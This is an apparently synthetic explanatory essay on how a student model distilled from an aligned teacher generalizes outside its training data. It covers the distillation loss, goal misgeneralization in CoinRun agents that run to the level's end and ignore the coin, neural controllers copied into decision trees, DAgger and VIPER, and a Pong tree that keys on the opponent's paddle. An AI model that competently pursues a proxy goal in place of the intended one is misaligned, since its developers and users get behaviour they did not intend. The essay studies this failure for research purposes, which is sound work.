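# How a student model's inductive biases change what it learns from an aligned teacher outside the training distribution

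## Distillation, inductive bias and goal misgeneralization

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large, expensive one. They run the teacher on a collection of inputs, the distillation set, and adjust the student until its outputs on those inputs are close to the teacher's. This procedure doesn't determine what the student does on other inputs, so its behaviour there depends on its inductive biases, which are whatever makes a learner favour one way of generalizing over another when both fit the training data. A developer who has built a model that pursues the right goal and then releases a distilled copy needs to know whether the copy pursues the same goal in situations outside the distillation set.

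### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They started from the fact that a trained classifier outputs more than its best guess. For each possible class $i$ the network computes a score $z_i$, the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

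$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers carry information that the correct label alone does not. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of a picture of a BMW, which has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A student that learns those ratios learns something about how the teacher generalizes.

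$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 5, 2 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 percent, so the carrot hardly affects training. At $T=4$ they are roughly 57, 27 and 16 percent. These flatter probabilities are the teacher's soft labels. The student trains at the same raised temperature, then returns to $T=1$ when it is used.

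Write $p(a\mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to answer $a$ on input $x$, and $q_\theta(a\mid x)$ for the student's, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. The loss on one input is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)=\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{q_\theta(a\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training minimizes its average over the distillation set. Many papers use the cross-entropy, $-\sum_a p\log q_\theta$, instead. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that the two differ only by the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change, so minimizing one minimizes the other. Where correct labels exist, Hinton and colleagues add a second term for them, with a lower weight, and multiply the soft-label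 term by $T^2$ because its gradients shrink as $1/T^2$.

Distillation worked well in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network". On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels.

### Language models, and who writes the text

A language model is a classifier applied repeatedly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The input $x$ becomes the prompt plus everything written so far, and the same loss applies at every position. Often, though, a developer has only the teacher's text and not its probabilities. The student then trains on answers sampled from the teacher as if they were ordinary training documents. A sampled answer shows one thing the teacher might have written, but not how likely the alternatives were.

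Both versions are off-policy, meaning the student trains on text from another source. In use, the student has to continue its own text, and after a wrong step in a mathematical solution, it has to continue from text that the teacher's solution never contained. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ per step leads to a total error on the order of $\epsilon n^2$ over $n$ steps, because early mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations and so to more mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score each token, so that the loss applies at the positions the student reached.

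On-policy methods often reverse the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,p)$. The order matters only when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate the difference with a two-peaked teacher distribution and a student that can only form a single bell curve. Minimizing the forward divergence gives a broad curve that covers both peaks and much of the low-probability region between them, while minimizing the reverse divergence gives a curve that fits one peak and misses the other.

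Distillation is now a routine part of building language models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained six of its smaller Qwen3 models in two phases, first on answers from larger models and then by on-policy distillation from a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then merging them by on-policy distillation into a single student, which is the model that users interact with.

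### Why the loss leaves other inputs open

The loss is an average over only the distillation set. Suppose the teacher returns $x$ for any number $x$, and the distillation set consists of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. One student also returns $x$, while another returns $x + x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$. The extra term is zero at all four inputs, so both students match the teacher there and have zero loss. At $x=4$, however, the first student returns 4 and the second returns 28. The same construction works for any finite distillation set and any chosen behaviour outside it.

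This underdetermination argument holds for learning in general. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a model's weights that both score well in training but behave differently at test time. According to the paper, which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as its initial weights. More data reduces the range of students that fit, and soft labels do too because they give more information about the teacher at each input. On-policy training adds the student's own mistakes to the supervised inputs, but the prompts still come from a collection that doesn't include every possible prompt.

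Existing theory does not close this gap. Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, prove that

$$\mathrm{gen}_S \le \mathrm{gen}_T + \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

where $\mathrm{gen}_S$ and $\mathrm{gen}_T$ are the expected gaps between error on the whole population and error on the training sample, for student and teacher, $\sigma$ measures how much the teacher's gap fluctuates, and $K$ is a KL divergence between the two training processes. It is a useful bound, but the population in it is the one the training inputs came from, so nothing follows for inputs of a different kind.

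A student can still generalize well to inputs missing from its distillation set. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the set and then tested the student on 3s. It misclassified 133 of 1,010. After they raised a single number in the network, the offset for the class "3", it misclassified only 14, an accuracy of 98.6 percent. They chose the size of the correction to do best on the test set, so the second result is slightly optimistic. The teacher's soft labels on the other digits contained information about which of them looked somewhat like a 3. The student was the same kind of network as the teacher with fewer units, so its inductive biases probably suited the task. A different kind of student trained on the same labels might have generalized differently to 3s.

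### Inductive bias and its sources

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples. The review *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) restates this definition and his argument that learning requires such a basis. More than one generalization always fits the training data, and at least one of those that fit gets every new case wrong.

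A student's inductive biases have several sources, the most obvious of which is architecture. Architecture determines which functions the model can represent and which it learns easily. If the student in the toy example could only represent straight lines, it would have to return 4 at $x=4$, even if the loss allowed other values there. A decision tree and a neural network trained on the same points will make quite different predictions between and beyond them.

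A student's starting weights also affect how it generalizes, even when nothing else changes. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) cites an experiment in which Weber and colleagues trained 50 copies of one model to replace symbols. All 50 scored above 99 percent on test items like the training items, but on the most variable set of unlike items their accuracy ranged from close to zero to over 90 percent. The same paper covers 100 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT, which also generalized very differently despite similar test scores. A language model's starting weights come from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, so the student begins distillation with associations that the distillation set may never cover.

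Pascanu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights, affects what kind of solution a network learns as well as how fast it learns it. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) gives a case from financial forecasting in which the optimizer determined which near-optimal function the model learned, even though test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

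In practice, these sources of inductive bias change together. Replacing a neural network with a decision tree changes the architecture, the starting point and the training algorithm, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a difference in what the student learned.

### Failing at the goal and failing at the task

A model that does badly on new inputs may be incompetent there, which is capability failure, or it may competently pursue a goal other than the intended one, which is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, so a model qualifies if its behaviour in the new setting amounts to doing some other task well, whether or not it represents a goal internally.

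The standard demonstration comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent without a teacher, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Training covered 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still jumped and dodged capably, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

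The agent was rewarded for touching the coin, which ended the episode. On the training levels, a reward for reaching the right-hand end instead would have gone to exactly the same runs. A coin-seeking policy and a right-moving policy would therefore have collected the same rewards, and training on ten times as many such levels would not have distinguished the two goals.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Such levels never provide a training signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy. They also prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. If distinguishing levels make up a share of the training levels no larger than the margin by which training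 may fall short of the best possible score, then some policy within that margin pursues the proxy everywhere. Whether training finds such a policy depends on inductive bias, which their model does not include.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a script that only moves right and jumps at random. This small difference suggests that the agent largely ignored the coin, since the extra 3.63 points may reflect only better survival. Their scoring differs from Langosco and colleagues', and the paper promotes a remedy belonging to Armstrong's company. However, Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a different test. In their replication, the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

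Two further results from Langosco and colleagues bear on inductive bias. To find out whether an agent had learned "go to the wall" or "move right", they built levels whose end wall it could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same experience, and Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases. In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape had fitted the reward equally well in training, but the agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

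Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. So an inductive bias can decide what a model learns when the data are ambiguous, but fairly mild evidence can override it. Providing that evidence requires knowing which feature to vary.

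To tell the two kinds of failure apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how likely a reward-seeking agent and a "device", a fixed rule with no goal, would each be to take a given path through the environment. In a small grid world, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's former location had a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent. The probability was 7 percent for a policy that had memorized a single route and moved at random elsewhere. They concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

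Shah and colleagues also require that, for a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count a model as capable if a little tuning would bring the ability out. This condition matters for small students because a student too weak to do what its teacher does has failed in capability, even if its behaviour looks purposeful.

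An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that simply fails. In a three-dimensional game that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When it was paired with a guide that took the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide skilfully and did far worse than a random policy. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) observe in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that better planning would usually reduce incompetence but can make a wrong goal more damaging. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so these experiments offer little evidence of how often it happens unprompted.

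### Aligned teachers and three questions

Suppose a teacher is trained on CoinRun levels with coins in random places and learns to go to the coin wherever it is. If a student is then distilled from it only on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end, every action in the distillation set is consistent with both seeking the coin and moving right. The student could learn either goal, even though the teacher learned to seek the coin.

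Here, an aligned teacher is one that pursues the intended goal on the inputs in question, including those outside the distillation set. This is much narrower than alignment in Ngo and colleagues' sense, where AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. The condition prevents the teacher's failures from being attributed to the student. For example, if the teacher also runs past the coin, a student that does so has copied it correctly.

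Three questions then apply to each case of a student and its teacher.

1. Did the student diverge from the teacher off distribution, that is, on inputs unlike those in the distillation set?
2. Did the student's inductive biases cause the divergence?
3. Was the result a failure of goal or a failure of capability?

A student diverges from its teacher when its fidelity is low. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, define fidelity as the student's ability to match the teacher's predictions, as distinct from its accuracy. They measure it by the share of inputs on which both models give the same top answer, and by the average KL divergence between their predictions. Raw agreement can be misleading because two unrelated models that are right 75 and 95 percent of the time must still agree on at least 70 percent of inputs. As a control, they distill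 a second student in the same way from an independent teacher. They count the first student's agreement with its teacher as copying only where it exceeds the second student's agreement with that teacher.

Low fidelity to the teacher can also be beneficial. Stanton and colleagues report that some students with the same architecture as their teacher were more accurate than the teacher, which would have been impossible if they had copied it perfectly. An aligned teacher has the right goal but may still make mistakes, and a student can improve on it by not reproducing them.

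A gap between student and teacher behavior outside the training distribution does not by itself show that the student's inductive biases caused it. The clearest evidence would come from training two students on the same distillation set from the same teacher, varying only one source of bias, and finding that they behave differently off distribution. Without such a comparison, the gap could have other causes, such as the student failing to match the teacher even on the distillation set.

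In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small language model on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, then made a teacher from it by reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14. They distilled that teacher on-policy into a student that started from the same pretrained weights. On problems within those two ranges, the student achieved 93 to 104 percent of the teacher's gain over the starting model, but on problems of 15 to 17 operations it achieved 76 to 86 percent. Because the student and teacher shared an architecture and starting weights, differences in either cannot explain the gap.

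They also distilled the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into the 8-billion one. The student reached 99.34 percent of the teacher's score on mathematics benchmarks close to its training data, but scored 3.73 percent lower on harder competition problems than it had before distillation. Here size and pretraining do differ between student and teacher. But in further experiments the loss disappeared once Wang and colleagues combined a more capable teacher with broader data, so narrow coverage is at least part of the cause. The student had become worse at mathematics, and no one has identified another goal that its wrong answers to competition problems serve.

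## A neural controller copied into a decision tree

A controller, or policy, takes the current state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and returns an action, such as how hard to push. Many good controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, but it is hard to prove that a network will never take a dangerous action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled neural controllers into decision trees for this reason. They could calculate in under 3 seconds how far a position in the video game Pong would have to shift before a tree changed its move. The same calculation for a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds on four positions and had not finished after an hour on a fifth.

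However, a tree extrapolates differently from the network it copies.

### How a tree extrapolates

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which usually compares one input with a threshold. The answers lead to an endpoint called a leaf. In a regression tree, which predicts a number, the leaf returns the average output of the training examples that reached it. The standard training algorithm, CART, chooses the test that reduces the error most, then repeats the process on each of the two groups of examples that the test creates.

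The tree's output is an average of training outputs, so it never leaves their range. Once an input has passed the last threshold, moving it further changes none of the test results, so the output stays constant. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, add that such trees are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

To see the size of the effect, suppose a machine should sit at position 0, $x$ is its displacement from there, and the teacher pushes back with force $u=-2x$. The distillation set covers $x$ evenly between $-1$ and 1. CART splits first at 0 and then at $-0.5$ and 0.5, which gives four leaves of equal width. The rightmost leaf covers $x$ from 0.5 to 1, where the teacher's outputs run from $-1$ to $-2$, so it returns their mean, $-1.5$.

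With $n$ equal leaves, the teacher's outputs within one leaf span $1/n$ of their full range, so their variance is $1/n^2$ of the total. The tree therefore explains $1-1/n^2$ of the variance in the teacher's outputs, and its rightmost leaf returns $-2(1-1/n)$. A tree with four leaves explains about 94 percent of the variance, which many people would consider a good copy, but at $x=3$ it returns $-1.5$ while the teacher returns $-6$. Forty leaves raise the explained variance to 99.9 percent but change the output at $x=3$ only to $-1.95$, and no number of leaves would take it past $-2$.

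Whether this matters depends on the machine. If it moves only when pushed, the tree still brings it back from $x=3$, but more slowly than the teacher would. If it also drifts outward at a speed equal to its distance from 0, then $dx/dt = x+u$. The teacher makes this $dx/dt=-x$, so the machine returns to 0 from any position. With the forty-leaf tree, the drift is stronger than the push at any position beyond 1.95, so the machine keeps moving outward. The tree pushes in the right direction throughout, so this is a capability failure. Testing the tree on more positions between $-1$ and 1 would not reveal it.

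A tree can avoid the problem if each leaf contains a linear formula. In this example, it would learn $-2x$ exactly and return $-6$ at $x=3$. But Andonovikj and colleagues point out that linear leaves can extrapolate aggressively and with unjustified confidence, especially when a leaf holds few training points. They instead put a Gaussian process in each leaf, a model that returns an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Their tree uses the leaf's average near its training points and shifts to the Gaussian process further away.

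### How neural networks extrapolate

A neural network given the same distillation set has no built-in reason to go flat at the edge. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network always computes a function made of linear pieces, so it must become linear eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved something more specific about how it does so after training. Take a direction $v$ from the origin and a point $x_0=tv$ along it. As $t$ grows, the trained network $f$ satisfies

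$$f(x_0+hv)-f(x_0)\;\to\;\beta_v h \quad\text{for any } h>0$$

where $\beta_v$ is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within $\epsilon$ of $\beta_v$ once $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$.

The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimal steps. Ordinary networks behaved similarly in experiments. Across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, a straight line accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in their predictions just outside the training range.

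A network that becomes linear outside the training data may still have the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues also prove that a network in the same regime recovers a linear teacher everywhere, given enough data, provided the training inputs come from a connected region that extends from the origin in every direction. In the constructed example, the interval from $-1$ to 1 meets this condition, so the network would return $-6$ at $x=3$. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to positive values, or held one input fixed, extrapolation became much worse. Such a restriction could easily arise with a real controller, because a good teacher keeps the system near its target, so some combinations of position and speed seldom occur.

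*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement more generally. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must include every bend in it. For example, a ReLU network trained on three teeth of a sawtooth curve will not reproduce the other forty-seven. Suppose the teacher in the constructed example never pushes with a force above 2. Its output then stops changing at $x=1$, where the distillation set ends. The tree's inductive bias suits this teacher better, because at $x=3$ the teacher returns $-2$, the forty-leaf tree returns $-1.95$, and a network that continues the line returns $-6$.

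Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small networks on $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3, using GELU, a smooth activation common in language models. Outside that range, the outputs of 14 networks kept growing on both sides. GELU approaches a straight line for large positive inputs and zero for large negative ones, but some hidden units respond to increasing $x$ and others to decreasing $x$, so each side has units that keep growing. One network with 64 units returned about 1,100 at $x=200$ and 1,180 at $x=-200$, where the true value is 40,000. In the one network that didn't grow on both sides, every unit responded to increasing $x$, and the left side went flat. A network with sigmoid activations, which level off in both directions, reached plateaus near 20 and 23.

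Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, with images and text, networks' predictions often drift instead towards a single constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. Under squared loss, that prediction is the average training label, and under cross-entropy it is the frequency of each label in the training data. They observed the drift on eight datasets, with convolutional networks and transformers.

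They attribute this to the weights of a trained network, which respond strongly to patterns in the training inputs and weakly to others. An unfamiliar input therefore produces a signal that shrinks from layer to layer, until the output depends mostly on the network's fixed offsets. In the trained networks they examined, those offsets alone produced nearly the best constant output.

A student's labels are the teacher's outputs, so the constant is their average over the distillation set. In the constructed example that average is 0, so a student that reverted to it at $x=3$ would not push at all. The table compares the possible students on the machine that drifts outward.

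| Controller | Output at $x=3$ | Speed of the machine, $dx/dt$ |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, $u=-2x$ | $-6$ | $-3$ (returning) |
| Tree with 4 leaves | $-1.5$ | $+1.5$ (running away) |
| Tree with 40 leaves | $-1.95$ | $+1.05$ (running away) |
| Tree with linear leaves | $-6$ | $-3$ (returning) |
| ReLU network that continues the line | $-6$ | $-3$ (returning) |
| Network that reverts to the average | $0$ | $+3$ (running away) |

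The default that a network reverts to also depends on what it learned to predict. Kang and colleagues used a ten-class image task with a reward of 1 for a right answer, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, a network that predicted the reward for each choice reverted to the average rewards. These were $-3.5$ for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in training.

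Rocha and colleagues expect the two patterns to occur in different settings. They expect unbounded growth from networks that predict an unrestricted number from a few inputs and have no normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and reversion where the inputs are high-dimensional or something limits the output. Normalization may not matter, since Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking signals in image networks without it. Reversion also has exceptions. Networks that estimated age from photographs of faces predicted higher ages as speckled noise increased, perhaps because they had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. Inputs deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier also moved its predictions away from the constant.

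By this division, a network that controls a pendulum from a few measurements should tend to extrapolate linearly, while one that uses camera images may revert to an average action.

### Distilled trees on control tasks

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured how much performance a neural controller loses when it is copied into a decision tree. They trained neural networks by reinforcement learning on five standard control tasks, then ran each network for 25 episodes to collect about 12,500 state-action pairs. They fitted trees to these pairs, allowing at most five or eight successive tests.

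They also trained trees by reinforcement learning, with no teacher, using their own method, SYMPOL. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model in small steps that follow the slope of the reward, which is a problem for trees because their thresholds are all-or-nothing. SYMPOL keeps the hard thresholds when the tree acts but treats them as smooth when calculating the adjustments.

The table gives average rewards over 25 test runs, five for each of five training runs. In CartPole, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and can score up to 500. In LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft. In Pendulum, it swings a pendulum up and holds it there. Pendulum scores are below zero, and scores closer to zero are better. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the teacher and the distilled tree, divided by the spread of the scores. Values above 0.8 conventionally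 count as large.

| Task | Neural teacher | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Tree trained directly | Effect size, depths 5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 | 0.63, 1.21 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 | 0.73, 0.34 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 | 4.78, 8.16 |
| MountainCar | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 | −2.01, −1.17 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1251 | −854 | −323 | 13.12, 4.10 |

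The distilled trees did slightly better than their teacher on MountainCar but lost most of its skill on Pendulum and LunarLander. The effect sizes are an imperfect measure of this loss because they also depend on how much scores vary between runs. On LunarLander, for example, the deeper tree has a larger effect size than the shallower one despite a better average score. The effect sizes are also calculated from the teacher's validation score and the student's test score. On Pendulum, the teacher's own score fell from −169 in validation to −191 in testing, an effect of 1.2 without any distillation.

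The directly trained tree helps separate two explanations for the losses: either a tree of this size cannot control the system well, or copying a neural network is a poor way to find one that can. On Pendulum, the copied depth-8 tree scored 663 points below its teacher, while the directly trained tree scored only 132 below. At least 80 percent of the copied tree's loss therefore cannot come from the limits of trees in general. Size doesn't explain it either, since the directly trained trees averaged 56 nodes (tests and leaves combined) on this task and the depth-8 trees averaged 388.

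On LunarLander, the depth-8 tree lost 391 points and the directly trained tree lost 298, about three quarters as much. On present evidence, the tree architecture itself lowers the score a lot on LunarLander and much less on Pendulum. This may overstate the limits of trees, because a better training method might find a better small tree.

A likely reason for the Pendulum result is that direct training can find a strategy that works with a few constant pushes, while the distilled tree has to approximate a strategy suited to a network, which can vary its push smoothly. The tree's constant output far outside the training data is probably not the main problem, because Pendulum limits both torque and speed.

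Marton and colleagues were promoting SYMPOL and tuned its settings for each task, so some of its advantage may come from that tuning. But the pattern held with a second reinforcement learning algorithm, where the Pendulum scores were −202 for the teacher, −1467 and −1526 for the distilled trees, and −502 for the directly trained tree.

Copying worked well on DoorKey, a grid-world task whose inputs are categories such as "wall" or "door", where the teacher, the distilled trees and the directly trained tree all scored between 0.958 and 0.963. It worked less well on another grid task with random starting positions, where the distilled trees scored 0.583 and 0.845 against the teacher's 0.963. Marton and colleagues attribute the successful cases to simpler environments without randomness, and suggest that a tree's single-feature tests suit categorical inputs. They also used a grid called DistShift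 to study goal misgeneralization, but in a directly trained tree, which has no teacher to diverge from.

These results don't fully establish that the tree's inductive biases caused its divergence from the teacher, because there was no second neural network trained on the same 12,500 pairs for comparison. If that network had matched the teacher on Pendulum, the tree's architecture would be the obvious cause, but if it had also failed, the small distillation set would be part of the cause. The tree's inability to balance a pendulum looks like a capability failure. Nothing in the results suggests that the tree was competently pursuing some other goal, although reward alone can't rule that out.

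### How a student's errors compound

In the constructed example, something outside the controller had to put the machine at $x=3$. A student can also reach such a state through its own mistakes. If it steers slightly too far left, it must next steer from a position nearer the edge of the road, where the teacher may never have been.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain the worst-case result from the introduction. Their student disagrees with its teacher with probability $\epsilon$ per step on states that the teacher visits. In the worst case, the student cannot recover from its first mistake, and every later step is wrong too. A mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps, so if one step costs at most 1, the expected extra cost is at most $T^2\epsilon$. For a 500-step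 task and an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is 250, whereas a student whose mistakes had no later effects would make half a mistake per run on average.

If the student instead has error rate $\epsilon$ on the states that it reaches itself, the bound becomes $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover quickly, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when one wrong action can ruin the whole run, and the bound is then no better than before.

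DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues designed to train on those states:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Run the student, and record what the teacher would have done in each state that the student reaches.
3. Add these pairs to the dataset, train a new student on all of it, and return to step 2.
4. After a set number of rounds, keep the student that does best in validation.

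Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A student trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, students trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle and never showed what to do when standing next to one. DAgger students reached such positions during training and learned to get out of them.

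The students in both games were simple linear models, so compounding errors are not limited to trees. A student's inductive bias affects which mistakes it makes first and what it does in the states those mistakes lead to. The same kind of student can avoid compounding errors if it is trained on a different distillation set.

DAgger's guarantee depends on the lowest error that any student of the chosen kind can achieve on the combined dataset. If no small tree can approximate the teacher on those states, more rounds will not help. *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, a 2021 paper on learning tree policies, warns that distillation methods of this family produce trees that perform poorly when the expert is hard for a tree to approximate. DAgger also needs a teacher that acts well in the states the student reaches. The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could simulate the consequences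 of its actions, but a neural teacher may be far from its training data in those states. It may then not be an aligned teacher there, in the introduction's sense.

### VIPER: copying the decisions that matter

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad, which wastes a small tree's limited number of leaves. When a pole is upright and still, pushing the cart left or right makes little difference. When it is about to fall, the wrong push ends the run. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, collects data as DAgger does but gives more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the teacher, and let $V(s)$ be the reward from following the teacher throughout. The weight of a state is

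$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the loss from taking the worst possible action there. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the dataset in proportion to these weights.

Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which the student that agrees with the teacher more often earns less reward. The teacher moves left along a row of states, then moves down at one point to collect a reward of $T$. A student that always moves left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that point, but collects nothing. A student that always moves right disagrees almost everywhere, but collects a reward at the other end that is less than 1 below the teacher's.

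The weighting allowed much smaller trees. In Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger's needed 7,967. On a simulated running robot, a regression tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its neural teacher. So a tree whose leaves return only constants can come close to a neural controller on a task with continuous actions, at least if the tree is large and encounters only familiar states.

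*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of states can matter. Li and colleagues ran VIPER on Pong with and without the student's own states in the dataset, limiting trees to a size of 80. With only the teacher's states, the score fell to −7.6. Their own method, which scores every possible action by how much reward it would gain or lose, used only the teacher's states and did about as well as full VIPER, which also used the student's. Its trees also kept to states much more like the teacher's, at a statistical distance of 0.087 compared with 0.345 for VIPER. VIPER's tree had learned to play well in a somewhat different way from its teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that states the teacher would never meet had influenced the tree's structure.

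They also found that trees limited to a single node outperformed the teacher on Acrobot, where the controller swings up a two-jointed arm. The trees averaged −84.3 and the teacher averaged −102.0.

VIPER does not help small trees on every task. When Marton and colleagues tried it on LunarLander, its trees scored −200 and −169, slightly worse than ordinary copies of the same depths and well below the −57 from direct training. VIPER's training data included states the student itself had reached, so compounding errors are unlikely to be the main cause of the loss on that task. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees do not perform as well as possible for their size.

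Even a tree with a perfect score can fail in states that testing missed. Bastani and colleagues distilled a neural controller for a simplified, one-player version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. Both averaged the maximum reward over 50 test games, but an automated prover then found that the tree could lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The neural controller did not fail in that case, although the researchers could not rule out that it might fail elsewhere. The tree had diverged from its teacher through lack of skill rather than a different aim. Because the tree was small enough to read, the researchers could find the region where it chose a bad action and add one test at the top to correct it. The prover then confirmed that the repaired tree never loses.

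## A Pong policy that tracks the opponent instead of the ball

The trees that copied controllers for Pendulum and LunarLander failed by losing skill. A student can also match its teacher's actions almost perfectly while relying on the wrong feature of its environment, and a decision tree that plays the Atari game Pong may be an example. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) used a method they call INTERPRETER to distill neural policies for Atari games into small trees, which they printed as short Python programs. The trees take a list of object positions as input instead of the screen image.

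In Pong, the player controls the right-hand paddle and the computer controls the left-hand one. The computer's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9 percent correlated. The program that Kohler and colleagues extracted has six conditional tests, one of which uses the opponent's height. The program reaches this test, and so tracks the opponent, only in some of the positions where the ball is towards the opponent's side. It then moves up or down depending on how high the opponent is. Elsewhere it mostly uses the vertical distance between the ball and its own paddle.

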